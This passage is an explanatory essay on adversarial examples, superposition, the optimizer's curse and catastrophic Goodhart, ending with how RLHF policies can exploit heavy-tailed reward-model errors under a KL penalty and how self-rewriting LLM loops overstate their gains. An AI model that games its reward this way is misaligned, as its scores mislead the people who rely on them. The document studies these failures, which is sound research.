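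They then used gradients to attack every network and recorded, for each picture, the smallest change that altered the network's answer. They summarised the results as the distortion at which 90 per cent of attacks succeed. Distortion is the squared change averaged over all the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The table gives the results for one network type, ResNet-50, in millionths. The last column follows because the largest pictures have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest.

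| Dataset and defence | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Average squared change | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, none | 13.5 | 1.72 | down 8-fold | up 5-fold |
| Food-30, adversarial training | 316 | 56.8 | down 6-fold | up 7-fold |
| ResynthDB, none | 6.93 | 0.053 | down 130-fold | down 3-fold |
| ResynthDB, adversarial training | 51.5 | 0.219 | down 235-fold | down 6-fold |

A distortion of 13.5 millionths corresponds to a typical change of about one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare the most robust network at each picture size, the distortion needed falls as pictures get larger, by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and over 20 on ResynthDB, as one would expect from Sören Mind's claim about dimension. The networks for larger pictures were typically more accurate on unaltered images, so accuracy did not protect them.

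In the linear model, a fixed gain in score requires an average squared change proportional to 1/d, so the total stays constant as the number of dimensions d grows. On Food-30, the total needed by ResNet-50 rose with d. On ResynthDB it fell, perhaps because the marks that distinguish one image generator from another are already faint. A small average change is hard to notice, but if each adjustment takes effort, the total matters too, and more dimensions do not always make the error easier to produce.

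An agent that wants a high score for one particular output has a harder task than an attacker who will settle for any wrong answer. In the study, forcing a chosen class always took a larger change than causing just any mistake, but the absolute difference shrank as the images got larger.

Some theorists have argued that adversarial inputs are unavoidable for every classifier when the inputs have many dimensions. They usually treat each image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. In this cube, nearly every point in a region that fills less than half the volume is close to the region's edge. If the images of each class are spread smoothly enough through the cube, nearly all of them are a small step from some other class, wherever the classifier draws the borders.

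Real images don't meet that condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box that holds all the images of one class and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixel values n grows, roughly as e^(−λn). For the seed pictures, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. These figures are approximate, because the team had to add many flipped, cropped and filtered copies to get stable estimates. With densities this concentrated, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial input drops below zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees that such inputs exist. A robust classifier would also require the classes to lie far enough apart, so the result doesn't show that one exists. It leaves open whether the weakness comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

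In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this fragility comes from the networks. They prove that, for inputs with d dimensions, a network can be only 1/√d times as robust as the best possible classifier. Their simplest case has d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label. Any two points lie about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest labelled point can withstand a change of about half that distance. The network instead has to output exactly 1 for a point's own label and 0 for all the others.

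In a linear network, this condition forces the weights for a label to be at right angles to the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one possible direction. A point has length about √d, but its component in that direction typically has length only about 1, and removing that component reduces the score for its label to zero. The network fits every training example perfectly but uses only a small part of the information that distinguishes them.

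The condition is strong, and the theorem gives a possible ratio that not every trained network will match. In experiments with 12 dimensions and network weights of the form the theory assumes, the predicted ratio averaged 0.33 and the measured ratio 0.36. Gao and colleagues also tested a large ImageNet network on four photographs of English springers. Switching its answer to "Afghan hound" required a change to the image of 6 to 8 per cent of half its distance to a real photograph of an Afghan hound. The network was fragile, but much less so than 1/√d would suggest if taken literally, since that ratio is about 0.3 per cent for an image of 150,528 values.

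### Features that share directions

Another explanation involves how a network stores features. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, the list of numbers that the layer passes on. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, their directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap.

Let vᵢ be the direction for feature i, with a length of 1, and let aᵢ be how strongly the feature is present. The activations are then h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and the network reads feature j by measuring how far h extends along vⱼ:

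reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from the other features, each weighted by the cosine of the angle between its direction and vⱼ.

A network can represent five features in two dimensions by giving them directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while all other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. If only one feature is present, at full strength, its neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31, which the network can remove by ignoring every reading below, say, 0.4. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are fully present, the absent feature gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which passes the threshold. The two present features each get only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which doesn't, so the output shows the absent feature and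 neither of the present ones.

On ordinary inputs this causes little trouble, because most features are absent most of the time and the two neighbours seldom occur together. A search for a high reading favours inputs that contain both. With more features, the search can reach the same reading while activating each one less. By the same arithmetic as in the linear model, if 1,000 features inside the network each overlap with the target by 0.05, activating each of them by only 0.02 gives the target a reading of 1.

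Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to represent classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes. They used the directions each network had learned to calculate which change to the input would do the most to replace one class with another. Then they ran a gradient attack to find a change independently. The cosine between the two changes, which would be 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random changes scored 0. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

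Attacks on one network also worked on another when the two had arranged their features alike. Transferred attacks succeeded 5 per cent of the time between networks trained on uncorrelated inputs, and 98 per cent of the time when strong correlations in the data had forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues studied how attacks on image classifiers affect classes other than the two they target. An attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On a ten-class task, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the final layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Narrowing the layer to two dimensions also cut accuracy from 89 to 59 per cent, so the strongest evidence comes from rather artificial networks. When the layer was not narrowed,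 the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as they increased a common training penalty on large weights, which suggests that superposition can also play a part in more ordinary training. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable to attack. For one kind of attack, the correlation between the number of features represented and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced both.

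Gorton and Lewis studied a full-sized image network, ResNet18, using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations down into a larger set of features, few of them active at once. The autoencoders worked better on more robust versions of ResNet18, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by combining features that seldom occur together. But Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition in ResNet18 directly, so for real networks they show only that robustness affects superposition, not that superposition affects robustness.

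### What remains disputed about the cause

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training does not reduce superposition everywhere, though it ought to if superposition were the main cause. The paper estimated how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference, and called this the layer's number of effective features. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number when networks had to tell only two classes apart, but cut it by up to 60 per cent when there were ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

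The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Both rely on sparse autoencoders to measure superposition indirectly, but Gorton and Lewis look at how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, whereas Bereska and colleagues look at how evenly activity is spread over its features. Counting features also ignores how they overlap. Gorton and Lewis found networks with equal amounts of superposition that differed in robustness, and Stevinson and colleagues argue that the particular overlaps determine which attacks work. A network could therefore gain features and still become harder to attack if training rearranged the overlaps that attacks exploit. Bereska and colleagues don't claim to have settled the causal question.

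Superposition might also fall as a by-product of a network dropping features. In Elimadi (2026), *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, small networks learned 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, they had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, and with fewer features to store, they had less superposition. On this account, the attack exploits fragile features, and superposition results partly from keeping them. However, the experiment's design nearly guaranteed this result, because the attack could change an input by a tenth of its length, which was several times the size of any weak feature.

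Older explanations also remain possible. Networks may be fragile because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, because the borders between classes curve sharply or run too close to the data, or because the data contains patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb. Gao and colleagues reject the last explanation as a full account, because networks trained only on robust patterns still fail under stronger attacks. Their own theorem is evidence against superposition as the only cause, because the network is fragile even in the simplest case, which has no more labels than dimensions and so lacks the crowding that defines superposition.

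The cause of this fragility determines what a better network could achieve. If it comes from crowded features, a larger network with room for them might avoid it, though Gorton and Lewis expect robustness to require giving up much of the capacity that superposition provides. If it comes from patterns in the data, a larger network won't help unless training also reduces its reliance on them. But both explanations mostly concern small changes to real inputs, so a network without superposition that resisted every small change could still give its highest score to a room at 40 degrees.

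## Overestimation from choosing the highest estimate

The optimizer's curse can arise even when an agent has no way to exploit its proxy. Suppose the program in the care home only picks one plan from a fixed list, and each plan's score has random errors but is right on average. The highest score will still tend to be too high.

### The proof

Number the options from 1 to n. Option i has a true value Vᵢ and an estimate Uᵢ. The estimates are unbiased given the true values, which means that if someone measured option i again and again, the average of Uᵢ would be Vᵢ. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option with the highest true value. Smith and Winkler showed that Uₖ is on average at least as high as Vₖ, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves it in one line:

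Uₖ − Vₖ ≥ Uₖ − Vₘ ≥ Uₘ − Vₘ.

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is truly better than m, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than k. The true values alone determine which option is m, so its error, Uₘ − Vₘ, averages zero, as it does for any fixed option. The error of the chosen option, k, is never smaller than m's error, so its average is zero or more.

The average is above zero whenever there is some chance that another option outscores m. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the condition as a chance of choosing wrongly, which is almost the same but misses the case where all the options are equally good. No choice is wrong in that case, but the winner's score is still too high on average, because the winner is the option with the most favorable error.

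Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse but weren't the first to notice it. J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about "postdecision surprise" in 1984, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) credits them with recognising it as a case of regression to the mean. Smith and Winkler cite a 1971 article on competitive bidding in a petroleum journal and a 1974 note on biased revenue estimates for investment projects. Q-learning, a method of learning which actions bring the most reward, has the same bias because it repeatedly takes the maximum of its own estimates.

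### How fast the bias grows

If all n options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the expected overestimate is that standard deviation times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to choosing the best of several outputs with a reward model, and notes that the expected maximum never exceeds √(2 ln n) and approaches it as n grows.

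| Number of options | Expected overestimate, in standard deviations of the error | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

If the scores in the care home have a standard deviation of five points around the truth, the highest score among 1,000 equally good plans will be about 16 points too high on average. This bias grows very slowly with the number of plans, reaching about 24 points with a million.

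Real differences between the options reduce the bias, because they make a lucky error less likely to change the winner. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with errors of standard deviation 1, but a mistake in the simulation made the bias look too small. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an overestimate of 0.54 when Δ is 1, up from 0.22 in the original article. When Δ is 2, the decision maker picks the best option 92 per cent of the time and still overestimates it by 0.21 on average.

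Shared errors also reduce the overestimation. In an example that Ben-Haim reproduces from the 2006 article, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time. If the two errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears.

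### Why selection favours poor measurements

When some options are harder to measure than others, choosing the highest estimate can lead to bad decisions as well as disappointment. Yudkowsky gives an example with ten options, all with unbiased estimates. Five options are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, with a standard deviation of 100.

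The best score among the good options will be about 12. A bad option scores higher than that if its error is above about 32, which is a third of a standard deviation. With five bad options, at least one does so about 90 per cent of the time. When a bad option has the highest score, that score averages about 108. An agent that picks the highest-scoring option therefore gets about −17 on average, although it could have had 10 by picking any of the good, well-measured options.

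The bad options in this case really are worse, but noise does harm even when the noisier options are just as good on average. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates a charity evaluator who ranks 30 projects by the estimated number of lives they would save per million dollars. The true effects were all drawn from one distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the projects and 200 for the others. Over 10,000 runs, one of the noisier projects had the top estimate 93 per cent of the time. An evaluator who ignored those projects saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the ranking.

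### The Gaussian case

If every option has the same amount of noise, the result is much milder. Suppose the true values V and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0, and their variances are 1 and 4. The score U is their sum, so its variance is 5, and V contributes one fifth of it. Because both distributions are normal, the expected true value of an option with score U is also one fifth of its score, or U/5.

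The standard deviation of U is √5, or about 2.24. Multiplying this by the expected maximum gives the winner's average score, and dividing that score by five gives the winner's average true value.

| Number of options | Winner's U | Winner's V | Overestimate | Best V on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 3.24 |
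| 1,000,000 | 10.88 | 2.18 | 8.70 | 4.86 |

The highest-scoring of 1,000 options has a score of about 7.25 but is worth only about 1.45. An agent that took the score at face value would expect about five times what it got. But it couldn't have chosen better with the information it had, since the expected value, U/5, is highest where U is highest. Adding options also helps, because the winner's V rises along with the overestimate. This is an example of regressional Goodhart, which Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls by far the most benign of the four kinds for this reason. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, likewise says the curse is in the over-optimistic forecast, not the decision.

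Two of the three claims about proxies therefore hold here. The agent overestimates V and falls short of the best option on the list, but harder selection doesn't lower V. The same is true if the error depends on V, provided U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated. Harder selection on U can lower V only if the correlation is negative, which an engineer would see in ordinary data before letting the agent choose anything.

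The Gaussian case is harmless because expected V rises with U over the whole range, which need not be true when the errors follow another distribution. Sören Mind instead attributes the harmlessness to the lack of high-level features to optimise through a flexible input, but that explanation doesn't fit well. The table would be the same if V were a resident's health and U a network's estimate of it, as long as the errors were normal, independent and equally large for every plan. Yudkowsky's ten options have neither high-level features nor flexible inputs, yet choosing the one with the highest score usually gives a bad one. A flexible input matters because it lets the agent leave the distribution on which the relation between U and V was measured. In Garrabrant's example, a limit on U and V also breaks the relation, even for an agent that only draws samples.

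### Ranking by posterior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what one believed beforehand. If true values have mean μ and variance σ²_V, and an estimate's error is independent and normal with variance σ²_X, the expected true value after seeing the estimate is

posterior mean = μ + α(U − μ), where α = σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_X).

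The noisier the estimate, the smaller α is and the further the posterior mean moves back towards μ. In the Gaussian case above, μ is 0 and α is 1/5.

This changes the decision for Yudkowsky's ten options. Their true values have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, so we can use a normal prior with that mean and standard deviation. α is then 0.98 for the well-measured options and 0.022 for the others. A good option that scores 12.3 has a posterior mean of about 12, while a bad one that scores 108 has a posterior mean of about −2.5. A bad option would have to score more than 760 to be chosen.

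If an agent chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, and its prior and noise model are right, the true value of its choice will equal that posterior mean on average. This is because the choice depends only on the estimates, and the posterior mean is by definition the expected true value given those estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that ranking by posterior mean leads to choices at least as good on average as ranking by raw estimates, because it picks the option with the highest expected true value given everything the agent has seen. If every option has the same prior and the same noise, the two rankings are identical, and using posterior means only improves the agent's forecast of the chosen option's value.

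Choosing the highest corrected estimate does not bring the overestimation back, because the corrected estimates are unbiased given the raw estimates, which the agent knows when it chooses. The raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, which the agent doesn't know. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) takes this explanation from Smith and Winkler's article, in reply to another commenter's objection that the correction merely produces a new batch of estimates with the same problem. The corrected estimates are biased given the true values, since they are too low on average for an option that is truly excellent.

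The guarantee fails if the agent is wrong about the noise. In the Gaussian case, suppose the agent believes the errors have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. It then uses α = 1/2 and expects about 3.62 from the best of 1,000 options, but gets 1.45. The mistake doesn't change which option it picks, so only its forecast is worse.

The mistake does more harm if it applies to only some of the options. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 500 plans and 4 for another 500, and the agent thinks it is 1 for all of them. The best score among the well-measured plans is about 4.3, and that plan is worth about 2.15. The best score among the poorly measured plans is about 12.5, and that plan is worth about 0.74. The agent halves both scores, chooses the poorly measured plan, and expects a value of 6.26. With the right variances, it would have chosen the well-measured plan,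 which is worth nearly three times as much.

The variances are hard to estimate accurately in practice. In his notes, Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) point out that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when selecting winners. A charity evaluator, as titotal says, sees only estimates, which mix the spread of true effects with the spread of errors.

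### When most changes are for the worse

If the program can leave things as they are instead of having to choose from the list, ordinary Gaussian noise can lead it to do harm. Suppose the present evening in the care home is worth 0, and the program scores it without error. The residents are doing well, so most proposed changes would make things worse. The proposals' true values have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 2. The best-scoring of 1,000 proposals will score about 4.25 and be worth about −1.55. A program that adopts the top proposal whenever its score is above 0 will therefore make the residents worse off while scoring the change as an improvement.

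A longer list increases the average loss at first. With a single proposal, the program adopts it only 9 per cent of the time, and the average loss is about 0.2. With 1,000 proposals, it nearly always adopts one, and the average loss is about eight times as large. The best proposal improves as the list grows, but the average loss would fall to zero only with tens of billions of proposals.

Ranking by posterior mean prevents the loss, because the program then changes the evening only if the posterior mean is above 0. Here that requires a score above 12. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general threshold for independent errors as −μσ²_X/σ²_V, measured from the status quo. A program that adopts anything with a positive score uses a threshold of 0, which is right only if the average proposal is neither better nor worse than the status quo.

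Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions, usually for the worse. In each round, one of Alibaba's open Qwen models wrote four new versions of its instructions. The system kept the version that scored highest on a small set of test questions, provided it beat the current one. In some runs, Hu and Tang also tested every version on 600 other questions to get a good estimate of its true accuracy. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites did, depending on the model and task.

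The Gaussian model predicted the average overstatement fairly well for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 test questions, the measured gain exceeded the real gain by 9.1 percentage points, against a prediction of 9.0. With 64 questions the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. Its predictions were less accurate for individual tasks. On a task of sorting bank customers' questions, the overstatement with 16 test questions was 12.9 points, against a prediction of 7.0.

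In later rounds the formula no longer strictly applies, because the system reused the same test questions. Each version's error on those questions stayed the same between rounds, and repeated selection could keep increasing the overestimate. In a pre-registered study, the score on 16 reused questions was 13 to 20 points above true accuracy by the end of the runs. A Bayesian acceptance rule that Hu and Tang had calibrated on pilot runs did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. They suggest that the current version's inflated score may itself act as a threshold, since a new version has to beat it, but their experiments don't isolate this effect.

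### Why a network's errors are not independent noise

A trained network's errors are fixed in the same way. If the program scores the same evening twice, it makes the same error twice, so averaging repeated scores doesn't help. If the noise were independent, the engineer could choose with one set of scores and then measure the winner again. The new score would be unbiased because its error played no part in the choice. Rescoring the winner with a second network may not remove the bias, because a network trained on the same kind of data may repeat the first one's mistakes.

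*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses a simple model to show how large the overestimate can be. A treatment can take any strength from 0 to 1. Say its benefit rises steadily to a peak of 1 at a strength of 0.99, then drops to 0 at full strength. An analyst with unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over all strengths fits a straight line through the origin. The line has a slope of 0.995, explains about 96 per cent of the variation in benefit, and is almost exactly right on average. The analyst therefore chooses full strength, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the real benefit is 0. Splitting the data and fitting a second line to check the first would give the same line and the same false prediction.

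The optimizer's curse theorem assumes that the estimate is unbiased for each option separately. The line is unbiased only in that its errors nearly cancel over all strengths, and tests on ordinary data can't show much more than that for a network. Bastani and colleagues also simulated matching refugees to cities, in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. They applied a standard method, which fits a predictive model, optimises the assignment and evaluates it with such a model, and got estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent using similar methods. Those gains may still be real, and one of the research groups has since estimated its gains without using a predictive model.

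A network's errors also tend to be similar for similar states. An error shared by every option doesn't affect the choice. If the error variance is 4, and 3 of that comes from an error common to all the options, only the remaining 1 affects which option is chosen. The overestimate from choosing among 1,000 equally good options is then 3.24 instead of 6.48. Errors shared only within groups of similar states also reduce the overestimate, but by less. A million evenings that differ only in who sits where may behave like a handful of independent draws, so treating them as a million independent options would exaggerate the bias.

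But similar errors in neighbouring states also help a search find overestimates. An agent that finds a slightly overrated evening can look nearby for a more overrated one, as the gradient and evolutionary searches on image classifiers did. If the errors are independent, one plan's score gives no information about the error in the next, so the agent can only draw more plans. By the √(2 ln n) limit, it would then need at least 5 × 10²¹ equally good options before it could expect an overestimate of 10 standard deviations.

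This also makes the Bayesian correction harder to apply. The correction depends on how large the errors are on the evenings the search will reach, but the nurses' records show only how large they are on ordinary evenings. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary evenings and 4 on strange ones, a program that relies on the records is in the same position as the agent with two groups of 500 plans. It will shrink every score by half and choose a strange evening.

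## How the distribution of errors decides the outcome

In the Gaussian case, the winner's true value kept rising as the list of options grew, even though the errors had four times the variance of the true values. Errors with the same variance but a different distribution can stop that rise, or reverse it until the true value is back at its starting level.

To compare distributions, suppose the agent draws plans at random, keeps those whose score U = V + X reaches a threshold t, and carries out one of those at random. Raising t increases the optimisation pressure, much as adding options to a list does. The designers care about E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value of the plans that pass. The model doesn't cover a search that builds on its earlier successes, such as gradient ascent.

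### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the chance of exceeding a high value x, and distributions differ in how fast this chance shrinks as x grows. For example, a normal error, an exponential error with rate 2, and a power-law error with a (0.577/x)³ chance of exceeding x all have a standard deviation of 0.5. If an error exceeds 4, the chance that it also exceeds 5 is about one in 80 million for the normal, 14 per cent for the exponential and 51 per cent for the power law. If an error exceeds 100, the chance that it also exceeds 101 is still 14 per cent for the exponential but 97 per cent for the power law.

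A random variable X is heavy-tailed if e^(ax) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive a, so its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, with the exponential as the borderline case.

Tails also determine how a large sum is divided between its parts. Two people whose heights add up to four metres are probably both very tall, because height has a light tail. If two people own a billion pounds between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it, because wealth has a heavy tail. A high score is a large sum of V and X, so it usually contains a good deal of both when the tails are light, and usually comes almost entirely from one of them when the tails are heavy.

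### What happens when the error is independent of the value

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa applied this idea to proxies in a 2023 post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. The later comment under the Arbital article reported the progress made in this post. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the full theorems, under the assumptions that X is independent of V and that V has a finite average.

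The theorem for light tails requires that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t rises, as it does for normal errors. If V has no upper limit, the average V of the plans that pass then rises without limit too. For any level c, a plan with V below c needs an error of more than t − c to pass, while any error above t − c − 1 is enough for a plan with V above c + 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one, so the share of passing plans with V below c goes to zero, however high c is.

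The theorem for heavy tails requires X to be subexponential, a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and the tail of V to be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. As the threshold rises, the average V of the plans that pass then returns to the average V of all plans. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart. It happens because the tail of X is so flat far out that an ordinary difference in V hardly changes a plan's chance of passing. With the power-law error and a threshold of 100, a plan with V = 3 is only about 10 per cent more likely to pass than one with V = 0. Plans with enormous V would pass easily, but they are too rare to raise the average noticeably.

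If V has a heavier tail than the error X, the error returns to its average and further optimisation raises only V. If their tails are equally heavy, a very high score is equally likely to come almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X, so V still grows. Exponential errors fall between the cases the two theorems cover. For instance, if V is standard normal and the error is exponential with rate λ, the average V of the plans that pass levels off at λ.

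The theorems describe what happens in the limit, but the effect can appear much earlier. Kwa and colleagues simulated choosing the best of n samples, with n up to 65,536, and in most runs made V's standard deviation twice that of the error. With normal errors, V kept rising up to the largest n. They also combined three moderately heavy-tailed error distributions with two distributions of V. In five of the six combinations, V peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined; in the sixth, it peaked much later. With an error so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, V never rose noticeably above its average.

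A commenter on the 2023 post objected to the word "catastrophic", since an agent that ends up with average V has done no worse than if it had not optimised. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill completely while learning another. With independent errors, selecting for high U cannot bring V below its average, but that average may be bad. A plan drawn at random from the nurses' records produces an ordinary evening, whereas a random arrangement of everything in the building would probably kill the residents. In a milder case, the program chooses among changes to a good evening that are worth −3 on average. As the list grew, heavy-tailed errors would still bring the winner's value back towards −3, whereas normal errors would eventually produce an improvement.

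### A feature with a ceiling

Sören Mind's fifth claim concerns unbounded noise on a feature that is bounded in the real world. A bounded V has the lightest tail possible, so any independent subexponential error meets the conditions of the heavy-tail theorem. As a test of the claim, the table gives the average V of the plans that pass when V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each of the three errors is added in turn.

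| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The overestimate grows without limit in every column. Since V is never above 1, a plan that scores 10 has an error of at least 9 whatever the distribution. But V approaches its maximum under normal error, levels off at about 0.66 under exponential error, and peaks at about 0.74 before falling back to its average under power-law error.

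The columns differ because a high V improves a plan's chance of passing by a different amount under each error distribution. At a threshold of 10, a perfect plan needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and a worthless one needs at least 10. The perfect plan is therefore about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ times as likely to pass under normal error, 7.4 times under exponential error, and 1.37 times under power-law error. As the threshold rises, this advantage grows for normal errors, stays the same for exponential ones, and disappears for power-law ones.

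Sören Mind is therefore right that the most promising data points are the ones with enormous noise. Whether they also have a low V depends on the tails, so if "the curse" means lost value, the claim needs a condition on the tails. The error distribution also affects how soon the agent finds such points. About one plan in 4,400 scores 10 or more under power-law error, compared with one in 150 million under exponential error and fewer than one in 10⁷³ under normal error.

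### When a better plan tends to score lower

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the correlation between U and V among the top scorers in several of the same cases. When V is uniform and the error is exponential, the correlation becomes exactly zero beyond some threshold. When both are normal, it approaches zero extremely slowly. When V is bounded and the error follows a power law, it becomes negative before returning to zero.

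The negative correlation arises because a power-law error large enough to get a plan past the threshold usually exceeds the size needed by a wide margin. With the power law used here, errors above x average 1.5x. At a threshold of 10, worthless plans need an error of at least 10 to pass, so those that pass have an average error and score of 15. Perfect plans, which have a value of 1, need an error of only 9, so those that pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. The worse plans that pass therefore score higher on average, and stricter selection favours them.

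A proxy can correlate highly with the true goal over all plans and still fail under strict selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99 and a thick-tailed error, selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent can be counter-productive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 would remain useful down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

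The turning point can also come very late. In one of their examples, V and the error both follow power laws, the error has the thicker tail, and V keeps rising until selection reaches about one in four million. An engineer who compared a few thousand plans would see only improvement. For log-normal error, whose tail is heavy but thinner than a power law's, their numerical results show V rising, falling, and then rising again to a higher level. They warn that this computation may be unreliable. The second rise cannot last, because log-normal error meets the conditions of the heavy-tail theorem, so V must eventually return to its average.

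### Why a KL penalty does not prevent it

Developers of language models often try to limit the damage by keeping the trained model close to the one they started with. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to produce text that it scores highly. The language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible output. Training maximises the average of the reward model's score, U, minus β times the KL divergence of the new policy P from the base policy Q, which is the sum over all outputs y of P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)). The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

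This penalty grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become. Suppose the base policy's errors follow the power law used above, and a new policy behaves the same way 99 per cent of the time but otherwise picks an output with an error above 1,000. Such outputs have an average error of 1,500, so the policy's average error rises by about 15, while the KL divergence is only 0.17. If the policy instead picks an output with an error above a million once in every 100,000 outputs, the average error again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence drops to 0.0003.

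Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The average of a light-tailed quantity can't rise like this, because it must approach the base policy's average as the KL divergence shrinks. If V lies between 0 and 1, for example, its average can move by at most 0.29 at a KL divergence of 0.17, and by at most 0.012 at 0.0003. Some policies therefore have a very high U, almost no penalty and nearly the same V as the base policy. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V is unbounded, the V of the best policy rises without limit as β falls towards zero.

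Kwa's post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024) adds that such a policy would be hard to recognise from its behaviour, since nearly everything it does matches the base policy. A commenter replied that the extreme outputs would first have to turn up in training, where their very large rewards would stand out as outliers. Kwa accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the post. The remaining worry was about future training methods that optimise better and don't let people see individual rewards.

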